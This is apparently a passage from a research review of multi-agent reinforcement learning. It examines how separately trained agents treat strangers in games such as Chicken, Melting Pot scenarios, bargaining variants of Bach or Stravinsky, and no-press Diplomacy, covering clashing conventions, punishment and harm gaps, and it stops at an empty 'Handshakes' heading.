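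An agent does best to play dove against a hawk, losing 2 instead of 10, and hawk against a dove, gaining 5 instead of nothing. A pair therefore does best to settle on one attacker and one agent that gives way, but the rules don't determine which agent takes which role. Rachum and colleagues measured an agent's aggressiveness as the share of rounds in which it played hawk. They counted one agent as dominating another if its aggressiveness towards that opponent exceeded the opponent's towards it by more than 0.55.

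The populations formed hierarchies in which agents near the top attacked almost everyone and agents near the bottom attacked almost no one. Which agents ended up on top was arbitrary. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies out of 32,768 possible, and none appeared in more than three populations. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

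The agents established dominance by recognising individual opponents. Dominance weakened as Rachum and colleagues replaced the opponent's identifying number with a random one in a larger share of episodes. Agents aimed their aggression at particular numbers, all of which belonged to training partners.

The researchers moved between zero and four agents from each of ten trained populations into a new group and filled the remaining places with untrained agents. They then trained these newcomers and repeated the procedure 30 times for each population. With two experienced agents in the group, the four newcomers reproduced a median of 80% of the original dominance relations among themselves. About half would match if the direction of each relation were random.

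An experienced agent keeps attacking whichever agents hold the numbers it learned to attack. A newcomer with a subordinate's number usually loses 10 when it plays hawk against its superior, so it learns to give way. The experienced agents cannot tell a newcomer from an old partner, so they have no basis for attacking it more.

The newcomer may still do worse at first than the old partner did. Suppose a dominant agent always plays hawk and an untrained agent chooses at random. The untrained agent loses 10 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 6 per round, whereas the old partner lost 2. The dominant agent goes from gaining 5 per round to losing 2.5 on average, even though it is no more aggressive than before.

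Rachum and colleagues didn't pair agents from two trained populations, but their rules allow a rough calculation. It assumes that dominant agents always play hawk and subordinates always play dove, that agents keep their numbers, and that the direction of dominance in one population is independent of the direction in the other. Two training partners then always play one hawk and one dove, for a joint return of 5 − 2 = 3. Two strangers have a one-in-four chance of both playing hawk (−20 together), a one-in-four chance of both playing dove (0) and an even chance of playing one of each (3), so their average joint return is −5 + 0 + 1.5 = −3.5.

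In this calculation, strangers do not attack more. Training partners play one hawk per round between them, and strangers average the same, because rounds with two hawks balance rounds with none. Yet strangers lose a combined 3.5 per round, while partners gain a combined 3, so a large harm gap appears in returns but not in attack counts. Real agents would probably show this pattern somewhat less strongly, since dominance in the experiment was strong but not always complete.

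### Other recent evidence

Most recent cross-play tests, including the one by Wolski and colleagues, report only scores. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* found that driving agents from different seeds had nearly the same success rate and realism as in self-play for every pair of cities tested. Neither test shows what the agents would do if attacking were possible and profitable.

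Some agents treat co-players differently because their designers built retaliation into them. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) tested such a method on several two-player games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Each agent predicts how the other will respond to each of its own actions and learns two policies. One policy adds an estimate of the other player's future reward to the agent's own, and the other policy subtracts it:

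Q_coop = Q_own + α · Q_other
Q_defect = Q_own − α · Q_other

Here Q_own is the agent's estimate of its own future reward. The agent never sees the other player's reward, so it calculates Q_other by making the same estimate with the two players' roles swapped. α sets how much weight the other player gets. The agent keeps a running measure of how cooperative the other player is and uses it to switch between the two policies, so whether it plays hostilely depends on how the other player behaves. Morri and colleagues report that a single agent of this kind can get agents that use standard learning methods to cooperate when they would otherwise end up defecting. Those agents were still learning as they played, so the result doesn't show how agents with fixed policies treat someone they have never met.

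Language models can also respond to defection by defecting, even when nobody designed them to punish. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) paired models of different sizes in 12 combinations on four games, with ten repetitions of each set-up. In one game, the larger models took turns so regularly that their moves looked balanced, but in some pairings one player outscored the other by up to 64 points over 50 rounds, a gap that move counts alone would not show.

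In the prisoner's dilemma, the larger models always cooperated with copies of themselves and with each other. They defected only against a model of 8 billion parameters, which itself defected first or nearly always. A copy is only a rough equivalent of a training partner, since these models did not learn the games together.

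## What happens when trained agents meet unfamiliar bots?

Researchers have tested trained agents with bots far more often than with agents from other training runs. Most of the results come from Melting Pot. They show how much trained agents gain or lose among strangers, but give much less information about what the agents do to the strangers.

### How a Melting Pot test works

A test, called a scenario, combines a game with a background population, the bots that fill some of the seats. Researchers can train their agents in the game for as long as they like, but the agents do not learn during the test. The main score is the average return of the tested agents, not counting the bots.

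Besides resident mode (tested agents in the majority) and visitor mode (in the minority), the suite has universalization mode, which has no strangers because copies of a single policy fill every seat. This mode exposes policies that work only when others behave differently. In Clean Up, for example, an agent can eat apples while its partners clean the river, but if every player does this, the river stays dirty and no apples grow.

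The first version of Melting Pot had 21 games and about 85 scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) has more than 50 games and more than 250 scenarios, and lets players in the same game have different roles.

### Bots made to order

The game software signals an event whenever something notable happens, such as one player eating an apple or hitting another with the beam. Designers attach rewards to these events to get the behaviour they want. For Capture the Flag, Leibo and colleagues gave their bots 1 point for hitting an opponent, 2 for hitting the opponent carrying the flag, 5 for picking up the other team's flag and 25 for capturing it. The tested agents get no points for hitting anyone in this game.

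When a behaviour is hard to produce with one reward, the designers train a network to pursue whichever of several goals it is given, and a short script switches the goals during play. The suite also has bots that cooperate until a partner defects, then defect on every player they meet for the rest of the episode, including those who have done nothing wrong.

Bots built this way are not neutral strangers, because Leibo and colleagues say that in several scenarios a successful group of agents should attack the bots or take advantage of them.

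| Game | Bots in the scenario | What the designers expect of the tested agents |
|---|---|---|
| Territory: Open | One bot that claims a lot of territory and seldom uses its beam | Often, tag it early so that it can't get in the way |
| Allelopathic Harvest | One bot that replants berries in a colour the group does not prefer | Tag it to limit its planting |
| Commons Harvest: Open | Two or six bots that tag often and pick patches bare | Tag them when they come too close to a patch |
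| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | Seven bots that cooperate with everyone | Defect on them |
| Clean Up | Four bots that clean the river and rarely eat | Eat apples and leave the cleaning to them |

The Territory bot is the clearest example of how a higher score may mean more harm to a stranger. The bot rarely attacks, and a player tagged in that game is out for the rest of the episode, yet agents that tag the bot at the start may score higher than agents that leave it alone.

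### The benchmark

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning methods. A3C is a well-established general method, V-MPO was a newer one with strong results on single-agent tasks, and OPRE was designed for games with several players. They also trained a prosocial version of each, in which every agent received the group's average reward. They trained each method once per game, with one agent per seat, and the agents learned together for 10⁹ steps each.

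The comparison also included agents that act at random and "exploiters", A3C agents trained directly on one scenario with its bots. Rescaling then gave the worst agent a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. An exploiter usually scored highest, but in some games the bots were too strong for a beginner to learn against, and in others the exploiters were too selfish to cooperate.

Many agents did well with their training partners and badly with bots. In Territory: Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward by claiming walls. A3C agents earned 236.3 each with their peaceful training partners and 186.4 when one aggressive bot replaced a partner. A single A3C agent among eight aggressive bots earned 27.3, although a player could do well there, since an exploiter in the same seat earned 273.4. The A3C agent probably lost most of its reward to attacks, because a tagged player never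 returns and its walls become unclaimed.

### Cooperators and defectors

Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix gives the most informative numbers. Eight players collect tokens that represent cooperation or defection, and when one player hits another with its beam, their tokens determine the payoffs. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Players usually carry a mixture of tokens, so payoffs often fall between these values. The table shows the average return of the tested agents.

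| Training | With training partners | Six agents and two defecting bots | One agent and seven cooperating bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own reward | 7.1 | 7.4 | 30.9 |
| A3C, prosocial | 20.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| OPRE, own reward | 7.1 | 7.3 | 28.2 |
| OPRE, prosocial | 22.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| V-MPO, own reward | 7.3 | 7.0 | 21.3 |
| V-MPO, prosocial | 18.6 | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Prosocial agents earned much higher returns than self-interested ones among their training partners, but lost about two thirds of that return when they faced two defecting bots. According to Leibo and colleagues, prosocial agents had learned only to cooperate, which left them open to exploitation. The rules of the game probably made this worse, because the player with the lower payoff disappears for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, while the winner keeps its tokens and can go straight on to the next cooperator.

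In the last column, prosocial agents earned only 5.5 to 6.0 even though the bots cooperated, so exploitation doesn't explain their low scores. A plausible reason is that an agent trained on the group's average payoff gains nothing by being the one who takes part in a profitable meeting, while its score among bots counts only its own payoffs.

Self-interested agents earned roughly three to four times as much from cooperating bots as from their training partners. An agent that defects on everybody would also earn four times as much per meeting with a cooperator as with another defector. It would do the same harm in both meetings, because a cooperative bot loses 3 points when the agent defects instead of cooperating (0 instead of 3), and so does a defecting partner (1 instead of 4). The exploitation is one-sided only with the bot, since the partner defects in return. The returns are therefore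 consistent with a policy that treats strangers and training partners alike, but they don't prove it, because the number of meetings may also differ.

A visitor can also do badly when nobody takes advantage of it. In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, two players who both choose stag get 4 each, and a player who chooses stag alone gets nothing. A player who chooses hare always gets 2, so it gains nothing when the other player chooses stag. Prosocial OPRE agents averaged 41.6 with their partners but only 2.4 when visiting bots that mostly choose hare, barely more than a random agent's 1.3. Self-interested OPRE agents scored 26.4 with the same bots.

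A single run per game is weak evidence, and some of these results did not hold when Agapiou and colleagues trained three runs per game with a retuned set-up and more scenarios. V-MPO, the best method in 2021, fell to second place, and A3C, improved and renamed ACB, rose from last to first. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but this time they did best in Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. Whether prosocial training leaves agents open to exploitation therefore depends on the set of bots and the details of training.

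### What happened to the bots

In an appendix, Leibo and colleagues report that bots received higher average returns when the tested agents had prosocial training. These agents had learned to raise their training partners' rewards, and the benefit extended to bots they had never met. This is the suite's best evidence that training affects how agents treat strangers.

Part of the benefit that bots get from prosocial agents may come from the same weakness that let defectors exploit those agents. In Chicken in the Matrix, a player who chooses hawk against dove gets 5, and the dove gets 2. Prosocial visitors raised the bots' return enormously in this game but also made it slightly more unequal among the bots. Leibo and colleagues suggest that some bots found a prosocial player to partner with or exploit and others did not.

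Prosocial training did not help the bots in chemistry and cooking games that require close teamwork, because the prosocial agents had not learned the games well. Agents that play badly can harm bots without attacking them. Agapiou and colleagues found that in one set of cooking scenarios, a random agent scored higher than any trained agent because it stayed out of the competent bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

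The analysis of the bots' returns has three limits as evidence about a harm gap. It leaves out resident mode, since a few bots give too small a sample, so it doesn't cover an established group meeting a lone stranger. It also rescales the returns, apparently so that the worst group of visitors gets 0 and the best gets 1. This ranks the visitors but doesn't show whether the bots would have done better without them. Because visitors are few, averaging also hides much of their effect on the bots. If one visitor reduces the total return of seven bots by 21 points, their average falls by only 3.

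### Who tagged whom

Researchers could use the suite to answer the question about attacks more directly, because its events can depend on which players are involved. For example, they could count how often tested agents tag each other and tag bots in the same episode. The published scores are returns, which depend on apples, walls and payoffs as well as tags.

Resident mode would suit counting how often agents tag strangers and training partners. In one Commons Harvest scenario, fourteen tested agents share the map with two bots, so each tested agent plays with thirteen training partners and two strangers. An agent that tags everyone equally often would direct 2/15 of its tags, or about 13%, at the bots. If 40% of its tags hit the bots, it tags each bot about four times as often as each partner (40/2 = 20 against 60/13 ≈ 4.6).

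Even that result could reflect how the bots behave rather than their unfamiliarity, since these bots tag others and strip apple patches bare. Counting only first strikes would exclude self-defence but not attempts to protect apples. The suite now includes an idle bot for Territory: Rooms, which is more useful because tagging it can't be retaliation, though agents may still tag it to get its room.

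### The 2023 contest

The most direct evidence of harm to bots comes from a 2023 contest described in *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024). Teams entered agents for four games: Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory: Rooms. In the final phase, the organisers tested entries from 23 teams on 51 scenarios the teams had not seen, with 80 episodes per scenario. Eight teams beat the best earlier baseline.

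The organisers define cooperative intelligence as the ability to reach one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, and they count the bots' returns as part of that welfare. But they ranked teams only by the tested agents' return, and high-ranking teams often left the bots with low returns. Videos of the matches also show tested agents coordinating with each other, often at the bots' expense. In one example, two tested agents remove the only bot from the game and then share the territory peacefully.

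A harm gap would produce this pattern, in which an agent attacks the stranger and not its partner. But the pattern comes from one illustrated match, and Trivedi and colleagues report returns rather than counts of attacks. The bots could also get lower returns without being attacked, because a team that claims more walls leaves fewer for everyone else.

Many of the agents also did not come from ordinary reinforcement learning. The highest-ranked entry was a set of hand-written rules for each game, and some entries had ways to recognise their own agents. Trivedi and colleagues found that hand-written rules neglected the bots more severely than learned policies did. They had assumed that learned policies would not exploit the difference between tested agents and bots, and had not planned for rules written to do so.

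The learned policies sometimes included aggression that their builders had rewarded. For Territory: Rooms, one team gave its agents 1 point for removing another player and 0.75 for capturing a wall. These agents practised partly against each other and partly among players that did nothing, so their reward for attacking did not depend on whether the target was a stranger. Another team also rewarded hitting others in Territory: Rooms, but in Allelopathic Harvest it got its best results with no reward for hitting and a penalty of 2 for being hit. These contest results show what builders do when only their own agents' score counts, but they are weak evidence about what agents learn without such rewards.

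Trivedi and colleagues concluded that several other measures of social welfare would have prevented antisocial behaviour better than the one they used, and recommended studying the effect on bots.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly extended performance measurement. *Beyond the high score* (2025) uses the contest's scores to estimate which cooperative abilities each entry had. Because those scores leave out the bots' returns, an entry that did well by harming bots can look as able as one that did well by cooperating with them.

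The contest's successor uses agents built on large language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some of these agents did well in particular scenarios but few did well across different settings and partners. In the reinforcement-learning suite, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tests a method for predicting a partner's intentions. Its agents played a two-player mining game with three of the official bots, none of which they had met in training, and outperformed the other methods in the comparison. The game's objective is cooperative, so a higher score is weak evidence of how the agents would treat a stranger they could profit from attacking.

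## How can clashing conventions cause harm without hostility?

In the lever game, agents from separate training runs fail to coordinate even though neither is hostile, because each run settled on its own convention. These agents don't care which lever they match on. Coordination is harder when agents do care, and the harm can be greater when they also punish anyone who departs from their convention.

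### Two reasonable agents that get nothing

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a standard game in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. Each player picks B or S without knowing the other's choice. The table gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

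| | Player 2 picks B | Player 2 picks S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 picks S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both ways of matching are stable, because a player who switches alone gets 0. Player 1 prefers to match on B, and player 2 prefers to match on S. Stastny and colleagues call this a bargaining problem, meaning a game with several stable outcomes where the players prefer different ones, and where any move away from one of these outcomes that helps one player hurts the other.

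A designer who wants an agent to be fair might give it a welfare function, which combines both players' payoffs into one number. Adding the payoffs gives 5 for B and 4 for S, so an agent that maximises the total picks B. Taking the lower payoff gives 1 for B and 2 for S, so an agent that protects the worse-off player picks S. If player 1 maximises the total and player 2 protects the worse-off player, player 1 picks B, player 2 picks S, and both get 0.

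Clashing conventions can leave both players with 0 even when neither is selfish. Suppose player 1 protects the worse-off and player 2 maximises the total. Player 1 then picks S, which is better for player 2, and player 2 picks B, which is better for player 1, so both get 0.

A third defensible principle, maximizing the product of the players' payoffs, leads to a different way to play from the other two. B and S each give a product of 4, but if the players choose between them by tossing a coin that both can see, they average 3 and 1.5, for a product of 4.5.

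In a symmetric version of the game, with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 3), a coin toss would settle the matter. It gives each player 2.5 on average, and every welfare function that treats the players alike recommends it. The asymmetric game has no such obvious compromise, but welfare functions still rule out some outcomes. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial principle would favour the second, even though player 2 would prefer it.

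### Four games in self-play and cross-play

Stastny and colleagues compared games that have one obvious way to cooperate with games that have several.

| Game | What the agents do | Ways to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate or defect in each round | One |
| Coin Game | Collect coins on a grid; any coin is worth 1, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour | One: take only your own colour |
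| Repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | Pick B or S in each round | Several |
| Bargaining Coin Game | Step onto a shared coin together, or take a separate coin that only the player of its colour can collect | Several |

In the bargaining Coin Game, the two players earn the most in total if they always go for the shared coin, but one gains more from it than the other. A more equal arrangement sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take its separate coin.

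The experiments used two learning methods. In LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), each agent takes into account how a change in its own policy will affect what its partner learns next. In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, the designer chooses a welfare function, which LOLA agents are not given. The agent learns a cooperative plan for both players that maximises this function, along with a punishment policy. It starts by following the plan and keeps a running total, called the debit, of what its partner has gained by departing from it. When it detects defection from the debit, it switches to the punishment policy for a time.

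Comparing scores between games with such different payoffs takes some care. For each welfare function w used in a game, the researchers computed

[w(result) − w(failure)] / [w(best possible) − w(failure)]

and took the highest value as the normalised score. A pair that cooperates perfectly by the standard of any one function scores 1, and a pair that fails to cooperate scores 0. In the concert game, for example, a pair that always matches on S gets 4/5 by the total but 2/2 by the worse-off player's payoff, so it scores 1. A pair that matches on B half the time and misses otherwise scores 0.5. The score therefore doesn't penalise agents for choosing one reasonable norm over another.

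Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the two bargaining games, their cooperation fell slightly when they had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. Most of these results appear only in charts, but an appendix gives cross-play scores for tit-for-tat agents in the bargaining Coin Game. The "inequality-averse" function is the players' total reward minus a penalty for differences in their recent rewards. Agents in the "either" row and column can use both functions.

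| Welfare function | Other player: total | Other player: inequality-averse | Other player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same single function averaged 0.885, and agents with different ones averaged 0.52. The two mismatched pairings scored 0.12 and 0.92, so whether two norms clash can depend on which player follows which norm. The disagreement probably matters only when the disadvantaged player aims for equality. That player then takes its separate coin, and a partner that maximises the total treats this as defection. With the roles reversed, the disadvantaged player keeps to the shared coin, and its partner has nothing to punish.

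The LOLA experiments give the clearest evidence that agents can develop clashing conventions without anyone building them in. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every cross-play pair cooperated. In the concert game, however, separate runs settled on different outcomes, and agents from runs with different outcomes failed to cooperate. In the bargaining Coin Game, most runs reached a fairly equal split, so the researchers found little extra failure between runs sorted into different norms.

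Some of the losses look milder because the researchers left out certain runs. In the concert game, they discarded tit-for-tat agents that were trained to maximise the total but learned the equal outcome instead. Had they kept these agents, some pairs with the same welfare function would have clashed too. Discarding them makes sense for studying the effect of welfare functions, but it understates how often separate runs with the same instructions learn different conventions.

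### From a missed chance to punishment

A pair that fails to match in the concert game loses a gain it could have made. Punishment goes further, because the punisher acts to lower the other player's reward. Failing to match and punishing look the same in this game, because each player's harshest move is also the one it makes if it merely holds out for the outcome it prefers. Player 1's harshest move is B, which leaves player 2 with at most 1, and player 2's is S, which leaves player 1 with at most 2.

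The tit-for-tat agents don't classify a mismatch in this game as defection, because a partner that plays S when the plan calls for B gets 0 instead of 1 and so gains nothing by departing from the plan.

In the bargaining Coin Game, a player can gain by departing from the plan. The tit-for-tat agents punished some moves as defection even though the other player was following an impartial welfare function. In the original method, the punisher plays selfishly. Stastny and colleagues made the punishment harsher by having the punisher minimise the other player's reward. It can do this by leaving its own coin on the grid, so that neither player collects anything. With perfect punishment, both players earn 0.

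This is active harm, and a harm matrix would show it mainly between strangers. But under the same rule, an agent would also punish its training partner for the same move. The partner seldom makes that move because it has learned the same plan. The designers chose the punishment policy, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces agents that punish this way. The normalised score also doesn't separate the loss caused by punishment from the loss caused by failing to collect shared coins together.

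Harsher punishment can make the harm from a single mismatch permanent. Stastny and colleagues prove this for a class of repeated games in which each agent follows its norm until the other first departs from it, then spends the rest of the game playing the move that most limits the other's payoff. Training partners that share a norm cooperate perfectly, because neither ever departs from it and the punishment is never carried out. Strangers with different norms must eventually disagree, and the one that sees a departure starts to punish. Punishment is itself a departure, so the other starts punishing too. From then on, each earns no more than it could have secured against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

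An agent can also learn what counts as defection. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, trained a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would reduce the punisher's reward the most. The network assigns each action a probability, and the punisher treats an action as defection if its probability is above an equal share, such as 25% when there are four actions. The punisher gives up some reward to fine the other agent, and the fine grows with the action's probability.

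The punisher also checks whether fining works. It divides the game into periods and sets its chance of punishing to 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection. If punishment failed in three of four periods, the chance drops to 0.25.

Tang and colleagues tested these agents with simple bots in a stag hunt and a repeated public goods game, in which players choose whether to pay into a common pot. At first, the agents often punished bots that always defected and bots that acted at random, but spared bots that always cooperated. They punished less over time when punishment had no effect. All these bots were strangers, so unfamiliarity alone did not trigger punishment. But the public goods game leaves little room for a clash of conventions, since paying into the pot looks the same whoever does it. In a game with several fair arrangements, a stranger that took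 a coin for the sake of equality would reduce the punisher's reward, and the network would probably treat it like any other defector.

Another test by Tang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much harm a bad standard for defection can do. They replaced the trained network with a randomly initialised one, so that punishment no longer tracked real harm, and trained the agents together as before. The group's reward fell from 24.6 to 0.01 in the Coin Game and from 19.0 to 0.01 in the stag hunt. These agents were training partners, and a random standard is worse than a reasonable but unfamiliar norm, so the result shows only that punishment can destroy cooperation when it follows the wrong signal.

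### Agents that can switch norms

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose a "norm-adaptive" agent that can play by more than one norm. It starts with one welfare function from a list. If the other player's behaviour fits a different function on the list, the agent draws a new function at random. It treats the behaviour as defection and punishes it only if it fits none of the functions. Checking the list first keeps the agent from punishing a player that merely has another idea of fairness.

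An agent that only maximised the total scored 0.12 with a partner that only accepted the inequality-averse function. The score rose to 0.69 when the partner could use either function, and to 0.91 when both players could. In the concert game, pairs failed to coordinate only when their lists had no function in common. An agent that can use several functions can therefore help with an unfamiliar norm only if its designers included that norm, and it also needs to know the other player's rewards.

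But others can exploit its flexibility. In the concert game, a flexible player 1 that meets a player 2 that accepts only S matches on S and gets 2 instead of 4. A flexible player 2 that meets a player 1 that accepts only B gets 1 instead of 2. This gives designers a reason to build inflexible agents. If two flexible agents end up on B half the time and on S half the time, the average payoffs for each combination, ignoring the rounds lost while searching, are as follows.

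| | Player 2 flexible | Player 2 accepts only S |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts only B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer does best to build an inflexible agent if the other's agent is flexible, and a flexible agent if it is not. Chicken, the game in which Rachum and colleagues' agents formed hierarchies, has the same structure. If two designers each expect the other to give way, their agents get nothing.

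Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose player 2 normally matches on S but is so accommodating that a player 1 who holds out for B averages more than 2. Player 1 then has a reason to hold out, so the agreement on S is no longer stable. Likewise, the agreement on B is unstable if player 1 lets a player 2 who holds out for S average more than 1. Agents that keep both agreements stable can therefore average at most 2 and 1 when their norms clash. They could reach that limit by matching on B a third of the time, matching on S a third of the time and failing to match the rest of the time. This is much better than 0 and 0, but their combined payoff is lower than under either agreement.

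### Norms enforced within one population

Stastny and colleagues' tit-for-tat agents follow norms written by their designers, but populations of agents can also learn to enforce rules, including pointless ones. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied groups that punish members for eating forbidden berries. Some berries are poisonous, but the harm comes later, so agents struggle to link the illness to the berry. Punishment comes sooner, which makes the lesson easier to learn. When the researchers added a taboo on a harmless berry, agents learned to punish violations and to comply faster and more reliably. The group also did better in the middle stages of learning, apparently because the extra rule gave its members more practice at enforcement.

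The experiment studies learning within a group that shares its taboos. It doesn't test how the group treats outsiders, but it suggests what might happen. An agent from a group without the extra taboo would eat the harmless berry, and its hosts would probably punish it as they punish each other. An agent from the stricter group would avoid that berry among more lenient hosts, so it would miss some food but escape punishment. If so, groups with more rules would do most of the harm, to strangers from groups with fewer.

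In *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) measured attacks during a dispute about a convention, though again among agents that trained together. In their game, Allelopathic Harvest, 24 agents eat and replant berries of five colours. A colour ripens faster the more of it there is, so everyone gains if the whole field is one colour. Each agent gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Agents can also zap each other, which removes the target for a while.

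The researchers divided the agents into four equal groups with different favourite colours. When the field started all one colour, the agents learned to leave it that way and didn't zap each other, even though the colour suited one group better than the rest. When the field started with equal amounts of all five colours, the same mix of agents zapped more, replanted each other's berries and earned less than a population with a single favourite colour. Different tastes therefore led to attacks when the agents still had to establish a convention, but not when one was already in place.

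With longer training, agents could adopt a convention even when they would have preferred another. In one set-up, 11 agents preferred red, and groups of 5, 4 and 4 preferred other colours. At first each group planted its own colour, but the blue group and later the yellow group switched to red. Nobody seems to have tested adding a stranger from a population that had settled on yellow, but it would presumably keep planting yellow in the red field, which might restart the dispute.

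### Diplomacy agents trained from scratch

The board game Diplomacy provides real encounters between strangers. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. In the no-press version, they can't talk to each other. Everyone gives orders at the same time, and players have to form temporary alliances to make progress. One ally might attack while the other supports the attack, but a support order works only if it exactly matches the move it supports. If both allies attack, or both offer support, the plan fails.

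Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it beat top human players, with an average score of 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. The humans were strangers to it, but this didn't put it at a disadvantage. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, neither player needs the other's help, and all equilibria give each player the same expected score, so an agent that has learned one equilibrium does no worse against an opponent that has learned another.

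Agents do need help in a seven-player game. One copy of an agent played with six copies of another, and then the arrangement was reversed. If all players were equally good, each would score 1/7, or about 14.3%. DipNet learned to imitate human games, SearchBot adds search to a model of human play, and HumanDNVI-NPU started from human play and then improved by self-play.

| DORA's opponent | One DORA among six opponents | One opponent among six DORAs |
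|---|---|---|
| A second DORA run with another seed | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |

DipNet is simply a weaker player than DORA, which scored well above an equal share when it was alone among six DipNets. In the other three rows, both kinds of agent scored below an equal share (14.3%) when they were alone. If one agent were just stronger than the other, it should have scored above that share when outnumbered, so being the odd one out was itself a disadvantage.

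The two DORA runs are the most useful comparison because the agents had the same training method but different random seeds. A lone DORA from one run scored 7.5%, while its six hosts averaged about 15.4%. A lone DORA from the other run scored 3.2%, while its hosts averaged about 16.1%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs settled on different equilibria. With only two runs, the size of the penalty is uncertain, even though the reported margins of error are 1 point or less.

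Bakhtin and colleagues report scores but not who attacked whom. A lone agent whose support orders match nobody else's plans probably has trouble defending its territory, and its neighbours gain by taking poorly defended supply centres. If so, a failure to coordinate leads to attacks that harm the stranger, even though the hosts would attack any player in the same position. It is also possible that the hosts cooperate against a player whose moves look unusual. The scores would look the same in either case, because they add up to 100% and whatever the lone player loses goes to the others.

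The results for HumanDNVI-NPU suggest that agents gradually get worse at playing with strangers as self-play continues. Alone among six SearchBots, the agent scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates, 34.3% after 100,000 and 28.4% after 300,000. A related agent, whose self-play training could also change the network that proposes moves, scored 20.5% after 100,000 updates and 18.6% after 300,000. Self-play made these agents much better than the human model they started from, but continued self-play moved them away from habits that their human-like opponents shared.

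*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes the same pattern in an earlier self-play agent, which did better among other self-play agents and worse among agents that imitate people. The paper's remedy is to penalize an agent for straying from a model of human play as it searches for strong moves, which keeps it close to familiar conventions while it improves. Agents with this penalty predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitators did and played much better.

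## Can trained agents recognise their own kind and treat others worse?

An agent can favour its training partners or be hostile to strangers only if it can observe some difference between them and its training has taught it to respond to that difference. If a stranger and a training partner produce the same observations, the agent acts the same way towards both. Clashing conventions can still cause harm, even if the agent has no sign that its partner is a stranger.

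### Cues that could give a stranger away

Appearance is the simplest cue, such as the numbers that Rachum and colleagues' agents used to identify their opponents. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes some entrants who tried to create their own cue. In Allelopathic Harvest, a team called rookie wanted its agents to turn blue, an unpopular colour, so that they could tell each other from the bots. But the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue, and noticed only on the last day.

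Position can also be a cue. If an agent's partner in Gathering always kept to the south, the agent could treat any player in the north as a stranger.

The other player's behaviour early in the episode is the most general cue, because separately trained agents rarely move alike for long. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) point out in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* that a mismatch can show as early as the second step. To use this cue later, an agent must remember what the other player did or see a trace of it in the world, such as an object out of place.

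### Why fixed partners teach no recognition

The payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix show when recognition is worth learning. Suppose a team wants the highest average payoff for its agents. A share p of the agents' meetings are with each other, and the rest are with bots that always cooperate. As before, an agent gets 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for defecting on a cooperator.

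| Rule the agents follow | Average payoff per meeting |
|---|---|
| Cooperate with everyone | 3 |
| Defect on everyone | 4 − 3p |
| Cooperate with their own kind and defect on bots | 4 − p |

If a third of an agent's meetings are with its own kind, the first two rules score 3 and the last scores 3.67. If all its meetings are with its own kind, recognition scores no better than cooperating with everyone. Training with fixed partners is the second case, so it gives an agent no reason to learn who is a stranger.

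Agents can lose a response to outsiders that their designers wanted. The contest team Tess-v1 rewarded its agents in Allelopathic Harvest for planting red berries and for removing players that planted other colours. When the agents trained only with each other, they all soon planted red, so there was nobody left to remove and they forgot that removing offenders earned a reward. The team therefore trained 8 of its agents with 8 players that acted at random, and later 4 with 12.

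Ordinary training doesn't discourage bad treatment of strangers. Sarkar and colleagues note that self-play leaves a policy underspecified in the many situations that the agents never reach, because any behaviour there gives the same self-play return. A policy could therefore contain a rule for harming strangers with almost no loss of return, but something other than self-play would have to put the rule there.

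### Handshakes

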